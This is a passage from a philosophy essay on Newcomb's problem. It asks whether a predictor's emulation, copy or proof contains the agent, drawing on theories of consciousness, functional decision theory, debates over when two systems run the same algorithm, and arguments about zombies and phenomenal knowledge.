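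*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, by Kanai and Ma, sets out a stricter functionalism, on which the right causal organisation has to belong to the computer's own physical states. It isn't enough that an observer can read the contents of memory as a list of neurons. Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation, systems with the same organisation have the same conscious properties, though they admit that this follows almost immediately from the definitions. They leave open whether an ordinary computer running an emulation meets their condition.

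Global workspace theory is more specific about the organisation. In this theory, specialised processes in the brain compete for access to a shared workspace, and information becomes conscious when the workspace broadcasts it to the rest. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* notes that conventional computers seem able to implement these features, and an accurate emulation of a brain would include them. Whether they would make the emulation conscious depends on how far the theory extends. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) describes a cautious reading, on which broadcasting is enough for consciousness in healthy adult humans but nothing follows about machines. She contrasts this with an ambitious reading that takes competition and broadcasting as evidence of consciousness anywhere. She objects that two outlying neurons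 joined to a tiny looped workspace would meet the theory's criteria, yet its supporters resist calling such a network conscious. This objection is less of a problem for the emulated human, who has everything that such a small network might be missing.

Integrated information theory (IIT) gives the opposite answer. It identifies experience with the way the parts of a physical system constrain one another. To measure this, one puts the parts into every possible state and records what each state implies about the states before and after it. One then finds the division of the system that changes these implications least. The size of that change is the system's integrated information, written Φ. Where sets of parts overlap, only the set with the highest Φ is conscious. Tononi and Koch (2015) argue in *Consciousness* that a computer emulating a brain would probably break up into many tiny sets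 with low Φ, because each element of a digital circuit is connected to only a few others. Each set might have a trace of experience, but none would have the experience of a person choosing between two boxes.

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues modelled a basic stored-program computer, made of simple on-off units and small enough to analyse, and had it simulate another system of such units, matching its function completely. According to IIT, the two systems differ in experience, whatever function the simulated system has. A program changes what is in a computer's memory, but it doesn't rewire the machine. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) draws the same conclusion about ordinary computers, whatever software they run, but allows that a silicon brain with a causal structure very like a natural one would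 be as conscious as we are. So on IIT, Chalmers's robot could be conscious while the emulation on a server is not, because of the server's architecture rather than its silicon.

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) turns the replacement argument against this position too, using variations on the original story. For instance, someone could remove the robot's chips a few at a time and have a central computer work out and transmit their outputs. The robot's behaviour would never change, but on IIT its experience would have to disappear at some point. Supporters of IIT can accept a sudden loss more easily than most. Tononi and Koch already predict that if someone gradually weakened the 200 million fibres joining the two halves of a brain, at some point a tiny further change would split one mind into two. Even if the Φ of every set of parts changes smoothly, the set with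 the highest Φ can switch abruptly. Chalmers's point about breaks in the laws of nature is therefore weaker against IIT, though it is still hard to believe that the robot could go on describing the game in detail after its experience had vanished.

Kanai and Ma question IIT's choice of parts. They argue that treating hardware elements as the units is a decision made from outside the system, and that the system's own units might be combinations of those elements. They add that IIT's conclusion about simulations depends on its rule that a system can be conscious at only one level of description. Without that rule, an emulated brain could be conscious at its own level regardless of what the underlying circuits do.

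Biological naturalism excludes the emulation for another reason. Seth (2025) argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation may not be enough for it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises his position as the view that consciousness serves to regulate a precarious body that has to keep itself in existence. The predictor's server has no such body. In an interview on Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, Seth says that some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to include metabolism. A predictor could simulate it, but the simulated metabolism would not keep anything alive.

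Much of the later discussion is about which feature of living things matters. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers the view indispensable to the science of AI consciousness but argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, also welcomes the view but thinks Seth probably relies too heavily on the idea that brains work by prediction. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a survey of theories, describes a version by Milinkovic and Aru on which consciousness may need a biological style of computation, one that is closely tied to energy use and cannot be separated into independent levels. Other materials could in principle support this style of computation. Seth considers artificial consciousness more plausible as machines become more brain-like or life-like.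 But none of these versions gives much support to the idea that an emulation on an ordinary server would be conscious.

The predictor's success counts against one form of biological naturalism. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel describes the view that consciousness requires some functional or behavioural sophistication that computers cannot achieve, perhaps because they have no metabolism. If the missing sophistication affected how people choose between the boxes, the emulation would sometimes choose differently from the original. A near-perfect record suggests that whatever the computer lacks makes little difference to this choice. A biological naturalist can reply that being alive affects what the chooser feels but not what they choose. That reply separates experience from judgement, and much the same separation makes Joe so implausible.

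### Copies and shortcuts

The theories come much closer together when the predictor copies an AI or uses a shortcut.

| Theory | Human emulated on an ordinary computer | AI copied onto like hardware | Proof or statistical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Conscious, if the emulation has the right organisation | Conscious if the original is | Not conscious |
| Global workspace theory (ambitious reading) | Probably conscious | Conscious if the original is | Not conscious |
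| Integrated information theory | No experience like a human's | Conscious if the original is | No experience like the agent's |
| Biological naturalism | Not conscious | Conscious if the original is, provided the copy is equally life-like | Not conscious |

Suppose the agent is a conscious AI. (Agents that are not conscious raise a separate problem.) The copy has the same program and memory and runs on a machine of the same design. It therefore has the same organisation as the original, and its circuits have the same Φ in the same states, so it shares the source of the original's experience whether that is organisation or a high Φ. The agent can conclude that the copy is conscious without knowing which theory is true, and without settling the question of substrate, on which the human case depended.

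This depends on the hardware being alike. On IIT, a conscious AI would need hardware very different from an ordinary computer's, perhaps chips wired like a brain. If the predictor ran that AI's program on an ordinary server, the AI would be in the same position as a human who is emulated. The condition is harder to meet on biological naturalism. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* notes that Seth is open to conscious AI that is in some relevant sense alive, and copying a living machine's stored bits might not copy what makes it alive. The doubt about substrate can also be removed for humans, if the predictor forecasts a person's choice by growing a flesh-and-blood duplicate like Dr. Evil's.

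According to Kanai and Ma, the copy is conscious and is also a second subject. They hold that two physically distinct systems with the same organisation are two instances of the process, just as two similar brains are two people. If they are right, the AI could be in either of two places, and under Elga's rule it should consider them equally likely.

The theories agree, for different reasons, that a proof or a statistical rule would not be conscious. Nothing in the proof competes for a workspace, and a proof on paper has no parts that constrain one another and no metabolism. A human predictor who works the proof out by hand is certainly conscious, but the experience is that of someone doing logic. A functionalist who looked only at outputs would have to count anything that gives the right ones as conscious. Kanai and Ma's earlier theory had this consequence for a lookup table that stores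 the right response to every possible sequence of inputs. Even that theory would exclude the predictor's proof, because the proof gives one answer to one problem, while the agent could respond to countless others.

Some models fall between a shortcut and a full run. Kanai and Ma describe a machine with two on-off variables, x and y. At each step x takes y's old value, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of x's old value and the input is 1. An engineer could reproduce its outputs with two registers that the machine overwrites at every step, with a long circuit that has separate components for each step, or with a table of answers. To hold y at 1 in the two-register machine, one would clamp a single component, which would change everything downstream. In the long circuit one would clamp a different component for every step, and the table may contain nothing that corresponds to y. Kanai and Ma conclude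 that these machines differ in organisation even though their outputs match, but leave open whether the difference matters for consciousness.

On IIT, a predictor's model can be conscious only if the network running it has loops. Tononi and Koch point out that, for a limited number of steps, a network whose signals only run forward can approximate the outputs of any network with loops. The forward-only network has a Φ of zero, so they call it a perfect zombie. A predictor could use such a network to simulate every step of an agent's deliberation without, on IIT, creating anyone conscious. A functionalist who thinks that loops matter only as part of the algorithm could disagree, and would then have to count the forward-only network as a place where the agent might be.

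It is also uncertain whether a simplified simulation would be conscious. Such a model might predict one choice correctly while leaving out much of the brain, and Bostrom and Chalmers both tie experience to fine-grained organisation. Assuming that small changes in organisation produce only proportionately small changes in experience, Kanai and Ma show that a near copy of a conscious system has nearly the same experience. Even if that assumption is true, it implies little about a model that leaves out half the brain.

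### Choosing without knowing which theory is true

Recent work gives an agent little reason to be confident about any of these theories. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes AI consciousness as still highly contested, partly because people disagree about whether computation is enough or specific biological mechanisms are needed. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) argues that experts don't know which systems could be conscious and won't know before people have built thousands or millions of disputable cases. He cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. He also cites Chalmers's 2023 estimate of a roughly 25% chance within a decade. These figures don't concern brain emulations, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that near-certainty in either direction is unusual among people who have thought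 about the question.

Suppose that a woman who knows she is conscious faces Newcomb's boxes, and that the predictor has emulated her brain on a server. Let f again be her credence that the emulation is conscious and has experiences matching hers. As before, her credence that she is the simulation is f/2 on the self-sampling assumption and f/(1 + f) on the self-indication assumption, so CDT recommends one box when f is above 2/1001 or 1/1000 respectively. Bostrom uses a step similar to the one behind f/2. He argues that if someone knows what fraction of people with human-type experiences are simulated, and has no evidence about whether she is one of them, her credence that she is simulated should equal that fraction.

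She can estimate f by dividing her confidence among the theories. Suppose she gives 70% to biological naturalism, 25% to IIT and 5% to a functionalism on which the emulation is conscious. She then thinks it 95% likely that she cannot be the simulation, and f is 5%. One-boxing still has better expected effects as long as the simulation would care what the original receives. The advantage is $24,025 on the self-sampling assumption and about $46,667 on the self-indication assumption. Two-boxing would become the better choice only if she cut her credence in functionalism from 5% to less than 0.2%. None of the arguments against functionalism seems strong enough to justify that.

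In Newcomb's problem, a small doubt about the theory of consciousness is enough to change what a causal reasoner should do. A smaller prize in the opaque box requires a higher f. If the transparent box holds $1,000, one-boxing is better only if the opaque prize is larger than $1,000 × (2/f − 1) on the self-sampling assumption, or $1,000/f on the self-indication assumption.

| Credence that the emulation is conscious | Opaque prize at which CDT switches to one box, self-sampling | The same, self-indication |
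|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| 25% | $7,000 | $4,000 |
| 5% | $39,000 | $20,000 |
| 1% | $199,000 | $100,000 |

At the smaller prizes in the table, the better choice for a human whom the predictor has emulated depends on the theory of consciousness. The theory hardly matters for a conscious AI that knows the predictor ran an exact copy of it on similar hardware, because f is then close to 1 on every theory. Taking one box is better for that AI as soon as the opaque prize is noticeably more than $1,000.

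When the predictor has used a proof, f is close to zero on every theory, and at the usual stakes a causal reasoner who holds the experience view should take both boxes. But a prize of $1 billion would lower the self-sampling threshold to about two in a million. The agent would then have to decide whether its credence that the proof contains its experience is that low, and probably no one's credences about consciousness are that precise.

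## The view that running the same decision algorithm is enough

An agent's decision algorithm is the part of its reasoning that takes in a decision problem and returns a choice. On the algorithm view, the predictor's model counts as one of the agent's locations for the purpose of deciding if it runs this algorithm. The silicon run does, so it counts even if it has no experience. An agent in front of the boxes therefore doesn't need a credence about what the model feels.

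The view takes its idea of an agent from functional decision theory (FDT). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) tells an agent to treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) describes agents as instantiations of a decision algorithm, combined with particular credences and values, and points out that one function can have many instantiations, much as two calculators can work out the same sum. Calculators don't have to be conscious to do this, and the idea doesn't require deciders to be conscious either.

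### When the same reasoning runs twice

One of FDT's developers has defended this way of thinking informally, starting from exact copies. Suppose an agent's reasoning runs in two places and the two runs have matched in every detail so far. He holds that no further fact settles which of them is the agent. Someone who knew everything physical about the world would know about both runs, but nothing they knew would single out one of them as "you". In his view, the word refers to both until they see different things.

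He compares this to tossing a coin and covering it, in a world where quantum mechanics makes both results happen. Looking at the coin splits the tosser into one person who sees heads and another who sees tails. Before the tosser looks, it makes no sense to ask which of these later people they already are, however biased the coin, because both share the same past. He extends this to copies as a confident guess. The extension is less secure because there is only one tosser before the split, whereas the original and the predictor's simulation are two physical things from the start. Someone who thinks that a person is a particular body, or a particular stream of experience, can accept his account of the coin and still believe that one of the runs is theirs.

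Müller (2025), a physicist, reaches a similar position by another route. *Algorithmic idealism* asks what an observer should expect to see next in a universe so large that random fluctuations produce many accidental copies of the observer's brain. Müller holds that the observer at a given moment is an abstract pattern that every copy realises, and he rejects the usual view that the observer is really one of the copies and doesn't know which. Consciousness has no fundamental role in the theory, and he expects only a very small subset of the patterns to describe anyone conscious. This gives the algorithm view some support, but Müller postulates that observers are patterns and does not derive it. His patterns also contain everything about an observer at a moment, so the theory supports the claim about complete copies but doesn't cover copies of the decision algorithm alone.

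If no fact settles which run is the agent, the payoff calculation has to change. Elga gives Dr. Evil even odds of being the duplicate because Dr. Evil doesn't know which one he is. On this account there is no such fact for him to be ignorant of, so c, the credence that one is the simulation, is not a credence about anything. The agent's choice occurs in both places. With a faithful simulation, one-boxing therefore gains $999,000, twice what Neal's causal reasoner expects to gain. A more cautious supporter of the algorithm view could keep Neal's two choosers and insist that the simulated one still gets half the credence even if it is unconscious. Both versions recommend taking one box.

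### What Omicron has to run

Exact copies of a whole mind are rare, and a predictor may not need one. FDT's defender imagines a predictor called Omicron who can foresee which boxes an agent will take, but not what the agent would draw if handed a pen. Predicting the drawing would require knowing a great deal about the agent's memories and moods, whereas the choice of boxes might come from a few lines of reasoning about the payoffs and the predictor's record. If Omicron's computer runs that reasoning, it has run the agent's decision algorithm without running the rest of the agent.

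Aaronson's claim that such a predictor could foresee anything else about the agent holds for his example of the agent who counts the letters in remembered names. That agent has made an obscure memory part of its decision algorithm, and Omicron would fail to predict it. An agent that reduces the problem to its payoffs leaves Omicron much less to model. The size of the decision algorithm therefore varies between agents. FDT's defender grants that the algorithm and the person are nearly the same thing when someone is still wavering over Newcomb's problem, swayed by temperament and the latest argument. Most people who think about the problem for the first time are probably in that position.

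Another argument for the view starts with a conscious simulation and gradually makes it rougher. Suppose the predictor emulates a whole brain, then deletes whatever has no effect on the choice, such as an itch, the hum of the lights or the memory of breakfast. In the end too little remains for anyone to think it conscious. Yet at every stage the program goes through the same reasons and returns the same answer, which the predictor uses to decide whether to fill the box. Some people who discuss Newcomb's problem online conclude that the case for one-boxing still holds when the simulation is too rough to be a person.

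A defender of the experience view can answer that the argument fails at the first deletion. An agent that feels an itch has evidence that it is not a program without one, and Elga's rule gives equal credence only to places that their occupants can't tell apart. But if the agent acts on this evidence and takes both boxes because it itches, then the itch affects the choice, and the predictor could not have deleted it without making the forecast unreliable. So if the predictor is accurate, the agent can notice the difference but can't base its choice on it. This seems to me the best argument for leaving experience out, although it establishes only that the difference is useless in deciding, and the experience view is about where the agent is.

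FDT's defender accepts that he doesn't personally control what Omicron did, because the full person, who feels the wind on their face, was never in Omicron's computer. On his view, the algorithm controls both what Omicron did and him. This consequence separates the two questions. He illustrates it with two calculations, the shorter representing the decision algorithm and the longer representing the whole person. Someone uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and bets on the result. Later, someone else uses another calculator to find out whether 1331 is prime, which involves checking 7 along the way. It would be odd to say that this longer calculation caused the bet, even though it includes the step that decided it.

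Omicron's model runs only a fragment of the agent, so "I might be in the predictor's computer" is not literally true, and Neal's argument cannot use it. A causal reasoner who asks what its own act might bring about has no credence to assign to being that model. The algorithm view has to say that the fragment is enough "for the purpose of deciding". This will persuade an agent that already judges its options by what follows if its algorithm returns one answer or the other, but it gives a strict causal theorist no reason to judge them that way.

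### From running the algorithm to depending on the choice

FDT's defender also says that a predictor who merely reasons correctly about the algorithm's result has instantiated it in the relevant sense. This is a much broader sense of "run" than the usual one. The critic in the online debate about taking consciousness as an input broadens it further by suggesting that anything that depends on an agent's choice has the agent somewhere in its computation or its past.

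It is close to a truism that nobody can calculate an ordinary effect of an agent's choice without working out the choice. If a boy breaks a window with a ball, for example, nobody could calculate the state of the window in the evening from the state of the street in the morning without working out what the boy did. The critic conjectures that the same is true of predictions. If the contents of the opaque box depend on the agent's choice, then something earlier must have worked out that choice, and the agent was in some sense there. This would mean that even a proof of what the agent will choose contains the agent, although nothing is run.

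The versions of the view differ over which of the predictor's models count.

| Predictor's model | Only complete copies count | The decision algorithm must run | Whatever depends on the choice counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation without experience | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omicron's small model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Proof of what the agent will choose | No | No | Yes |
| Statistics about church membership or bowling scores | No | No | Not if the choice makes no difference to them |

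The critic's opponent in the debate objected that the suggestion conflates the claim that working out the prediction means working out what I do with the claim that the prediction contains my consciousness. The critic answered that these might turn out to be the same, but drew a distinction when pressed. A transcript of a conversation exists only because the speakers spoke, but it is not conscious.

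The critic's main reason for joining the two ideas is that notions with the same role in reasoning should count as one notion. If one could build a mind that asks where it might be and another that asks what depends on its choice, and no question put to them ever revealed a difference, insisting on the distinction would seem pointless. The critic compares this to the discovery that something with the structure of the natural numbers exists inside what people had regarded as pure logic, which led them to doubt that arithmetic and logic were separate subjects.

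A robot facing Newcomb's problem gives a weight of one half to each half of Neal's payoff table. Its programmer could describe this weight as the probability that the robot is the simulation, or as how much the robot cares about the effects of the simulation's choice. Either way, the robot gets Neal's figure of $499,500 in favour of taking one box. The critic says the two descriptions would differ only in the comments in the robot's code.

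This works for the choice of boxes, but a probability also affects what the robot should expect. If the half is a probability, the robot should assign a probability of one half to the predictor being about to switch it off, whereas if the half measures how much the robot cares, it should expect nothing in particular. The critic's premise is also only a hope so far, because nobody has a finished theory of either self-location or dependence to compare. The opponent rejected the premise outright, arguing that giving the same answer as someone is different from thinking as they do.

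The critic called the view fairly plausible but far from settled, and did not recall anyone else putting it so strongly. Much of the uncertainty was about what "instance of an agent" and "logical cause" mean. The critic also allowed that wherever the view seems to put an agent somewhere absurd, one could conclude instead that the absurd thing doesn't really depend on the agent's choice. This makes the view hard to refute, but it also means the view predicts very little until someone defines dependence independently. No accepted definition exists. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that FDT's proponents admit they lack a satisfactory account of the impossible suppositions it relies on, such as a fixed function returning a different output from the one it does return.

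### Finding the agent in too many places

The opponent tested the suggestion with a box that only outputs "true". A reliable predictor tells the agent that the box's output will match the agent's answer to some question, so the two are linked as far as the agent knows. If an agent is located in everything linked to its choice, then this agent is in the box. Because the box's output doesn't depend on the question, the predictor could also tell a second person that the box will match their answer to a quite different question. On the strong reading, the box would then be having both people's experiences at once.

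The critic replied by asking how the agent came to be in this situation. The predictor may have simulated the agent, seen that it would answer "true", and picked a box to match. It would have picked a different box if the agent were going to answer "false". If the box was selected this way, the agent is in the simulation that guided the selection, and nobody is in the box. Alternatively, the match may be a coincidence, and the agent trusts the predictor for no good reason. Then the agent has a poor picture of the world, and its strange conclusions are unsurprising.

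The critic saw two possibilities if the predictor is only fairly good. If the agent can already foresee the prediction, it learns nothing more from its own choice, and the link between choice and prediction disappears. If it can't, the predictor must know something about the agent that the agent doesn't, perhaps from watching it make similar decisions, and the forecast then depends on earlier instances of the agent. This last step seems weak to me. A record of what someone chose last year does come from an earlier instance of that person, but a predictor can use it without anyone having run the person's reasoning about *this* problem.

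The opponent then changed the example so that the agent cannot see how the predictor works. The agent has been able to inspect only a Truth Tester, which has inspected the predictor's code and confirmed that the predictor is accurate. The predictor announces that the direction in which the agent is about to turn its head corresponds exactly to the path of a certain asteroid. Because the agent does not know the asteroid's orbit, its next movement is linked, from its own point of view, to that path.

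The critic conceded that this case was a difficulty. The first reply was that the asteroid is like the box. An asteroid is so unlikely to mirror somebody's thinking that the agent should suspect the predictor of foreseeing the movement first and then searching for an asteroid, or a formula, that fits. With a long enough list of asteroids, some path will always match. But the agent knows *which* asteroid the predictor has named. Suppose the agent turns its head left if the asteroid passes east of some star, and right if it passes west. On the common-sense view, the orbit was settled long ago, and the predictor would have named another asteroid if the agent had been going to turn the other way. Yet once the asteroid is named, the agent will learn something about its orbit by turning its head. The critic saw that the box had posed the same problem all along, and was left asking what sense of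 "varies with" could guarantee that a copy of the agent lies somewhere upstream.

The obvious repair is to say that the orbit doesn't depend on the choice because nothing in its history ran the agent's reasoning. But anyone who says this has stopped using dependence to find the agent and is looking for the algorithm again. Neither case is a problem for the narrower view, since neither the box nor the asteroid runs anything like a decision algorithm. Its defenders do have to explain what it takes for a physical thing to run one.

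### Whether there is a fact about which algorithm is running

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that whether two physical processes run the same algorithm depends on how someone interprets them. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except for its minus signs. Asked for 2 + 2, the first shows 4 and the second shows –4. If "–" has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the result. If people in that country write "–" in front of *positive* numbers, it simply adds. The same would be true of an agent and a predictor's simulation of it. The agent should then take one box on one interpretation and both boxes on another, and nothing would favour either interpretation.

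Related doubts are older than FDT. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle held that which algorithm a physical system carries out depends on the observer, and it describes as still open the question of what makes two processes carry out the same algorithm. If any mapping from physical states to steps of an algorithm is enough, the agent is again in far too many places. MacAskill supposes that some process in the US economy happens to match the agent's algorithm. To ask what would follow if its algorithm gave a different answer, the agent would then have to imagine a different economy as well.

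Several people have answered that the calculators are a poor example. A commenter on MacAskill's essay called them "clearly isomorphic" and compared them to an agent that answers "one-box" while its simulation answers "une boîte". *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) spells this out. Two functions f and g match if there is a reversible relabelling α of the inputs and another, β, of the outputs, such that

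g(α(x)) = β(f(x))

for every input x that the relabelling covers. For the calculators, α leaves the sum as it is and β changes the sign of the answer, so β(4) = –4. It doesn't matter what the foreign manufacturer meant by the sign. An agent that knows the relabelling can tell what one machine will show from what the other shows.

The economy needs a different answer, because someone ingenious enough could write a relabelling for it too. *Pragmatic FDT* counts a match only if the agent could find it, check it and gain by acting on it, and notes that nobody has proposed such a match between a brain and the US economy. One could add that the calculators' relabelling is a single rule that also works for sums nobody has tried. To relabel the economy, someone would have to know the algorithm's answers already and write them into the dictionary, so the dictionary would do all the computing. Kanai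 and Ma's test, which involves clamping a component and observing what changes downstream, would also reveal that the economy isn't doing the computing.

The practical answer is a problem for anyone who wanted a fact about where the agent is. *Pragmatic FDT* accepts that agents with different abilities to find matches will rightly decide differently. Whether the predictor's computer is one of my locations would then depend partly on how good I am at finding matches. That is tolerable if a location is only a tool for making decisions, but very odd if it is somewhere I might actually be.

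The critic from the consciousness debate also commented on MacAskill's essay, taking the opposite view. They argued that there had better be a fact about which computation is running, because a computational theory of mind needs one too. In their view, whether an animal is suffering should depend on what its brain is computing, and an account on which every process runs countless algorithms at once has failed. This reply is effective against functionalists who hold the experience view, because they need to know whether the simulation has the brain's organisation, but not against someone who accepts integrated information theory or biological naturalism, which tie consciousness to physical structure or to life.

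Relabelling also leaves open how much has to match. A function specifies which output goes with each input, whereas an algorithm is a way of getting from the input to the output. *Pragmatic FDT* requires only the same function, so two sorting programs that work quite differently can count as equivalent. A commenter on *I want to review FDT; are my criticisms legitimate?* likewise wants a decision theory to recognise algorithms that differ inside but give the same results. *Pragmatic FDT* even allows a match over only the part of the behaviour that bears on the decision. But if the decision is a single answer to a single question, a box that outputs "true" matches any agent that answers "true". To exclude the box, one has to require that its output *would* have been different if the agent's had been. A supporter of the algorithm view can meet this requirement by comparing how the systems respond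 to a range of problems, as one would when testing a calculator.

The same requirement helps with a paradox from *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026). Two people play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The other player was psychologically identical to me until the game began, and they defect. If I defect too, we seem to be running the same algorithm, so I should cooperate, because my choice and theirs go together. But if I cooperate, we are evidently running different algorithms, so I should defect. This circle arises only if sharing an algorithm depends on what we both end up doing. If it depends on how each of us would respond to the various problems we might face, the answer is settled before either of us moves.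 If we would respond alike, I could never have cooperated while they defected. Otherwise, our shared history was misleading evidence that we were running the same algorithm.

This view is harder to apply to near copies than to exact ones. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that there is an answer to whether a change in one's own algorithm would change a brother's, or whether a change in Claude Opus 4.6 would change Claude Opus 4.7. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* reports that FDT still has no account of when two algorithms are close enough, and that without one it would reliably cooperate only with exact copies of itself, down to the source code. This matters for Newcomb's problem because a predictor's model will usually be an approximation, as Omicron's certainly is.

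MacAskill expects any line drawn here to produce absurd jumps. One could start with a brain lesion that merely goes along with one-boxing and alter it little by little until it became a full-blown predictor. At some point a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one. Commenters replied that good advice often switches suddenly, as when one hotel becomes slightly cheaper than another. The comparison is fair only if something relevant changes gradually up to the switch, and the agent's confidence in the match could play that part. Let q be its credence that the model shares its decision algorithm closely enough for their choices to agree. If they do share it, one-boxing is better by $999,000, and if not, it costs $1,000. The expected gain is

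q × $999,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000,

which is positive when q is above one in a thousand. As the model becomes cruder, q falls and the gain shrinks smoothly to nothing, so the switch comes where the stakes balance. This deals with an agent that is unsure whether the model runs its algorithm. If MacAskill is right that often there is no fact to be unsure about, q is no better defined than c was for two exact copies.

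## Whether an agent can tell from its own experience that it is not the simulation

On the experience view, an agent can rule out being the predictor's silicon simulation by reasoning "I am conscious, the simulation is not, so I am not the simulation". The argument is valid, but it is irrelevant on the algorithm view, where the simulation counts as one of the agent's locations whether or not it is conscious.

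But a faithful simulation goes through the argument too, because the predictor has copied whatever leads the original to say "I am conscious". In Aaronson's post, the agent tries to prove that he is real by pinching himself. This doesn't prove it, because his simulated double also pinches itself and announces that it is real. Aaronson thinks the double is the same person. If it is a zombie instead, nobody feels its pinch, but its choice still determines what goes into the opaque box.

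*P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* argues that a thing without experience would still have reason to talk about experience. It concludes that zombies would end up talking about the mysterious redness of red even if they didn't start out claiming to be conscious. The difficulty at the boxes doesn't depend on this claim, because the simulation inherits such talk from the original, whereas the essay's zombies have to arrive at it by themselves.

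The difficulty also arises for people who think that experience has effects. Experience might be something living tissue does, and it might help cause the original's sentence. The simulation would then represent that activity with numbers in memory, which would lead to further numbers and eventually to the same sentence.

### Experience as evidence

If experience is evidence, the original has evidence that the simulation lacks. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, describes in detail how this could be so. He starts from Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has only ever seen black and white. When she first sees something red, she attends to the experience and forms a concept of its quality. Chalmers argues that the quality itself helps determine what her concept means. He imagines an Inverted Mary,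 physically identical to her, who experiences red things the way other people experience green things. Both women say they now know what red looks like, but they have learned different things.

A Zombie Mary would say the same. Chalmers compares the concept to a slot that an experience has to fill. Zombie Mary has no experience, so her concept is most plausibly empty, and her belief about what she sees is either false or has no content.

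This gives Chalmers an answer to the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, whose argument is close to the problem of the simulation. Shoemaker argues that if something could function exactly as a person does without having experience, it would have the same beliefs about its experience as the person, formed by the same mechanisms. Those beliefs would be false and unjustified, so the person's beliefs would be unjustified too. Chalmers denies that the two have the same beliefs. He holds that the person's belief contains an experience as a part, so it differs from the duplicate's in what it means and how it came about.

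Chalmers calls a subject's relation to its own experiences "acquaintance". He suggests that someone who is acquainted with a quality and attends to it without confusion may be able to rule out every possibility in which that quality is absent. If he is right, the original and the silicon run both produce the sentence "I am conscious" but do not express the same thought with it. The original can then rule out being the run, so c, its credence that it is the simulation, is zero.

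Chalmers thinks that a belief about an experience cannot be false if it applies a concept formed from that same experience. Most beliefs about experience don't meet this condition. For example, someone who expects a burn and briefly takes a cold sensation for a hot one has misapplied a concept they already had. Chalmers also accepts that people can be wrong about whether a belief meets the condition. A simulation of Mary would classify its belief as meeting it, just as she does. In response to a similar worry, Chalmers says that acquaintance makes people certain of their experiences, not of facts about their beliefs. On this view, Mary can rule out that she is seeing only grey without being able to prove that her belief has the right foundation.

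### Evidence that reasoning can use

On a rival account, only what can affect reasoning counts as evidence. The original and the simulation take the same steps from the same starting points, including the sentence "I am conscious", so on this account they have the same evidence. The original's experience may be real and important, but it gives the original no evidence that would lead it to choose differently.

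Dretske, in *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?*, gives this account some support, although he is not writing about simulations or choices. He is sure that people know they are not zombies, and asks how they know. Someone reading a newspaper is aware of the newspaper, and the newspaper would be the same if they shut their eyes. They can feel the difference between glass and sandpaper, but the difference between feeling glass and not feeling it is not a difference in texture. Dretske concludes that people cannot tell from what they perceive that they are perceiving it.

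Dretske argues that even pain can't show you that you are not a zombie, although nobody can have a pain without feeling it. He compares pain to a "crock", his word for a rock that you are seeing. There could be no crocks if you were a zombie, so if you knew that there was a crock in your garden, you would know that you were not a zombie. But a crock looks exactly like a rock, so you can't tell by looking which it is. Similarly, he calls what remains of a pain without the awareness of it "protopain". Protopain has every feature that a person notices in the pain, so noticing those features can't show that it is pain and not protopain. He thinks introspection doesn't help either. He knows *that* he sees a bottle of beer, but he doesn't find the seeing as a second object whose features tell him that he sees it.

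Some philosophers who heard an early draft offered Dretske an easier answer. If zombies have no beliefs at all, nobody can falsely believe that they are not a zombie, so the belief that one is not a zombie is perfectly reliable. Dretske thinks this is too simple, because it fails if zombies can have beliefs and lack only feelings. He also denies that a belief counts as knowledge merely because it cannot be false. For example, only living things have beliefs, so if someone believes that a physical condition necessary for life holds, the belief must be true, but they may have no grounds for it.

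In a note, Dretske objects that Chalmers's earlier work does not explain how having an experience makes anyone aware of having it. The account of Mary's concept offers an explanation by making her experience part of her belief, so she doesn't have to inspect it as she would a bottle in the fridge. Dretske assumes that people learn facts by noticing the features of objects, but self-knowledge may not have to work that way. His examples better support the narrower point that whatever gives the original its knowledge doesn't seem to give it anything more to reason from, and everything it can reason from has a counterpart in the simulation.

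Schneider and Olum discuss another case in which two thinkers mean different things by the same words. Some philosophers would argue that when a simulated person says "I am a computer simulation", the words refer to computers inside the simulated world, so the statement is false. Schneider and Olum answer that this difference in meaning comes from the thinkers' surroundings and that neither thinker has access to it, so neither can tell which one it is. The difference Chalmers describes is not in the surroundings, so the same answer does not apply to it. A man who knows only that his glass holds water, and knows no chemistry, cannot rule out that it holds some other liquid that looks the same, whereas Mary, looking at a tomato, can rule out that she is having the experience that grass gives her.

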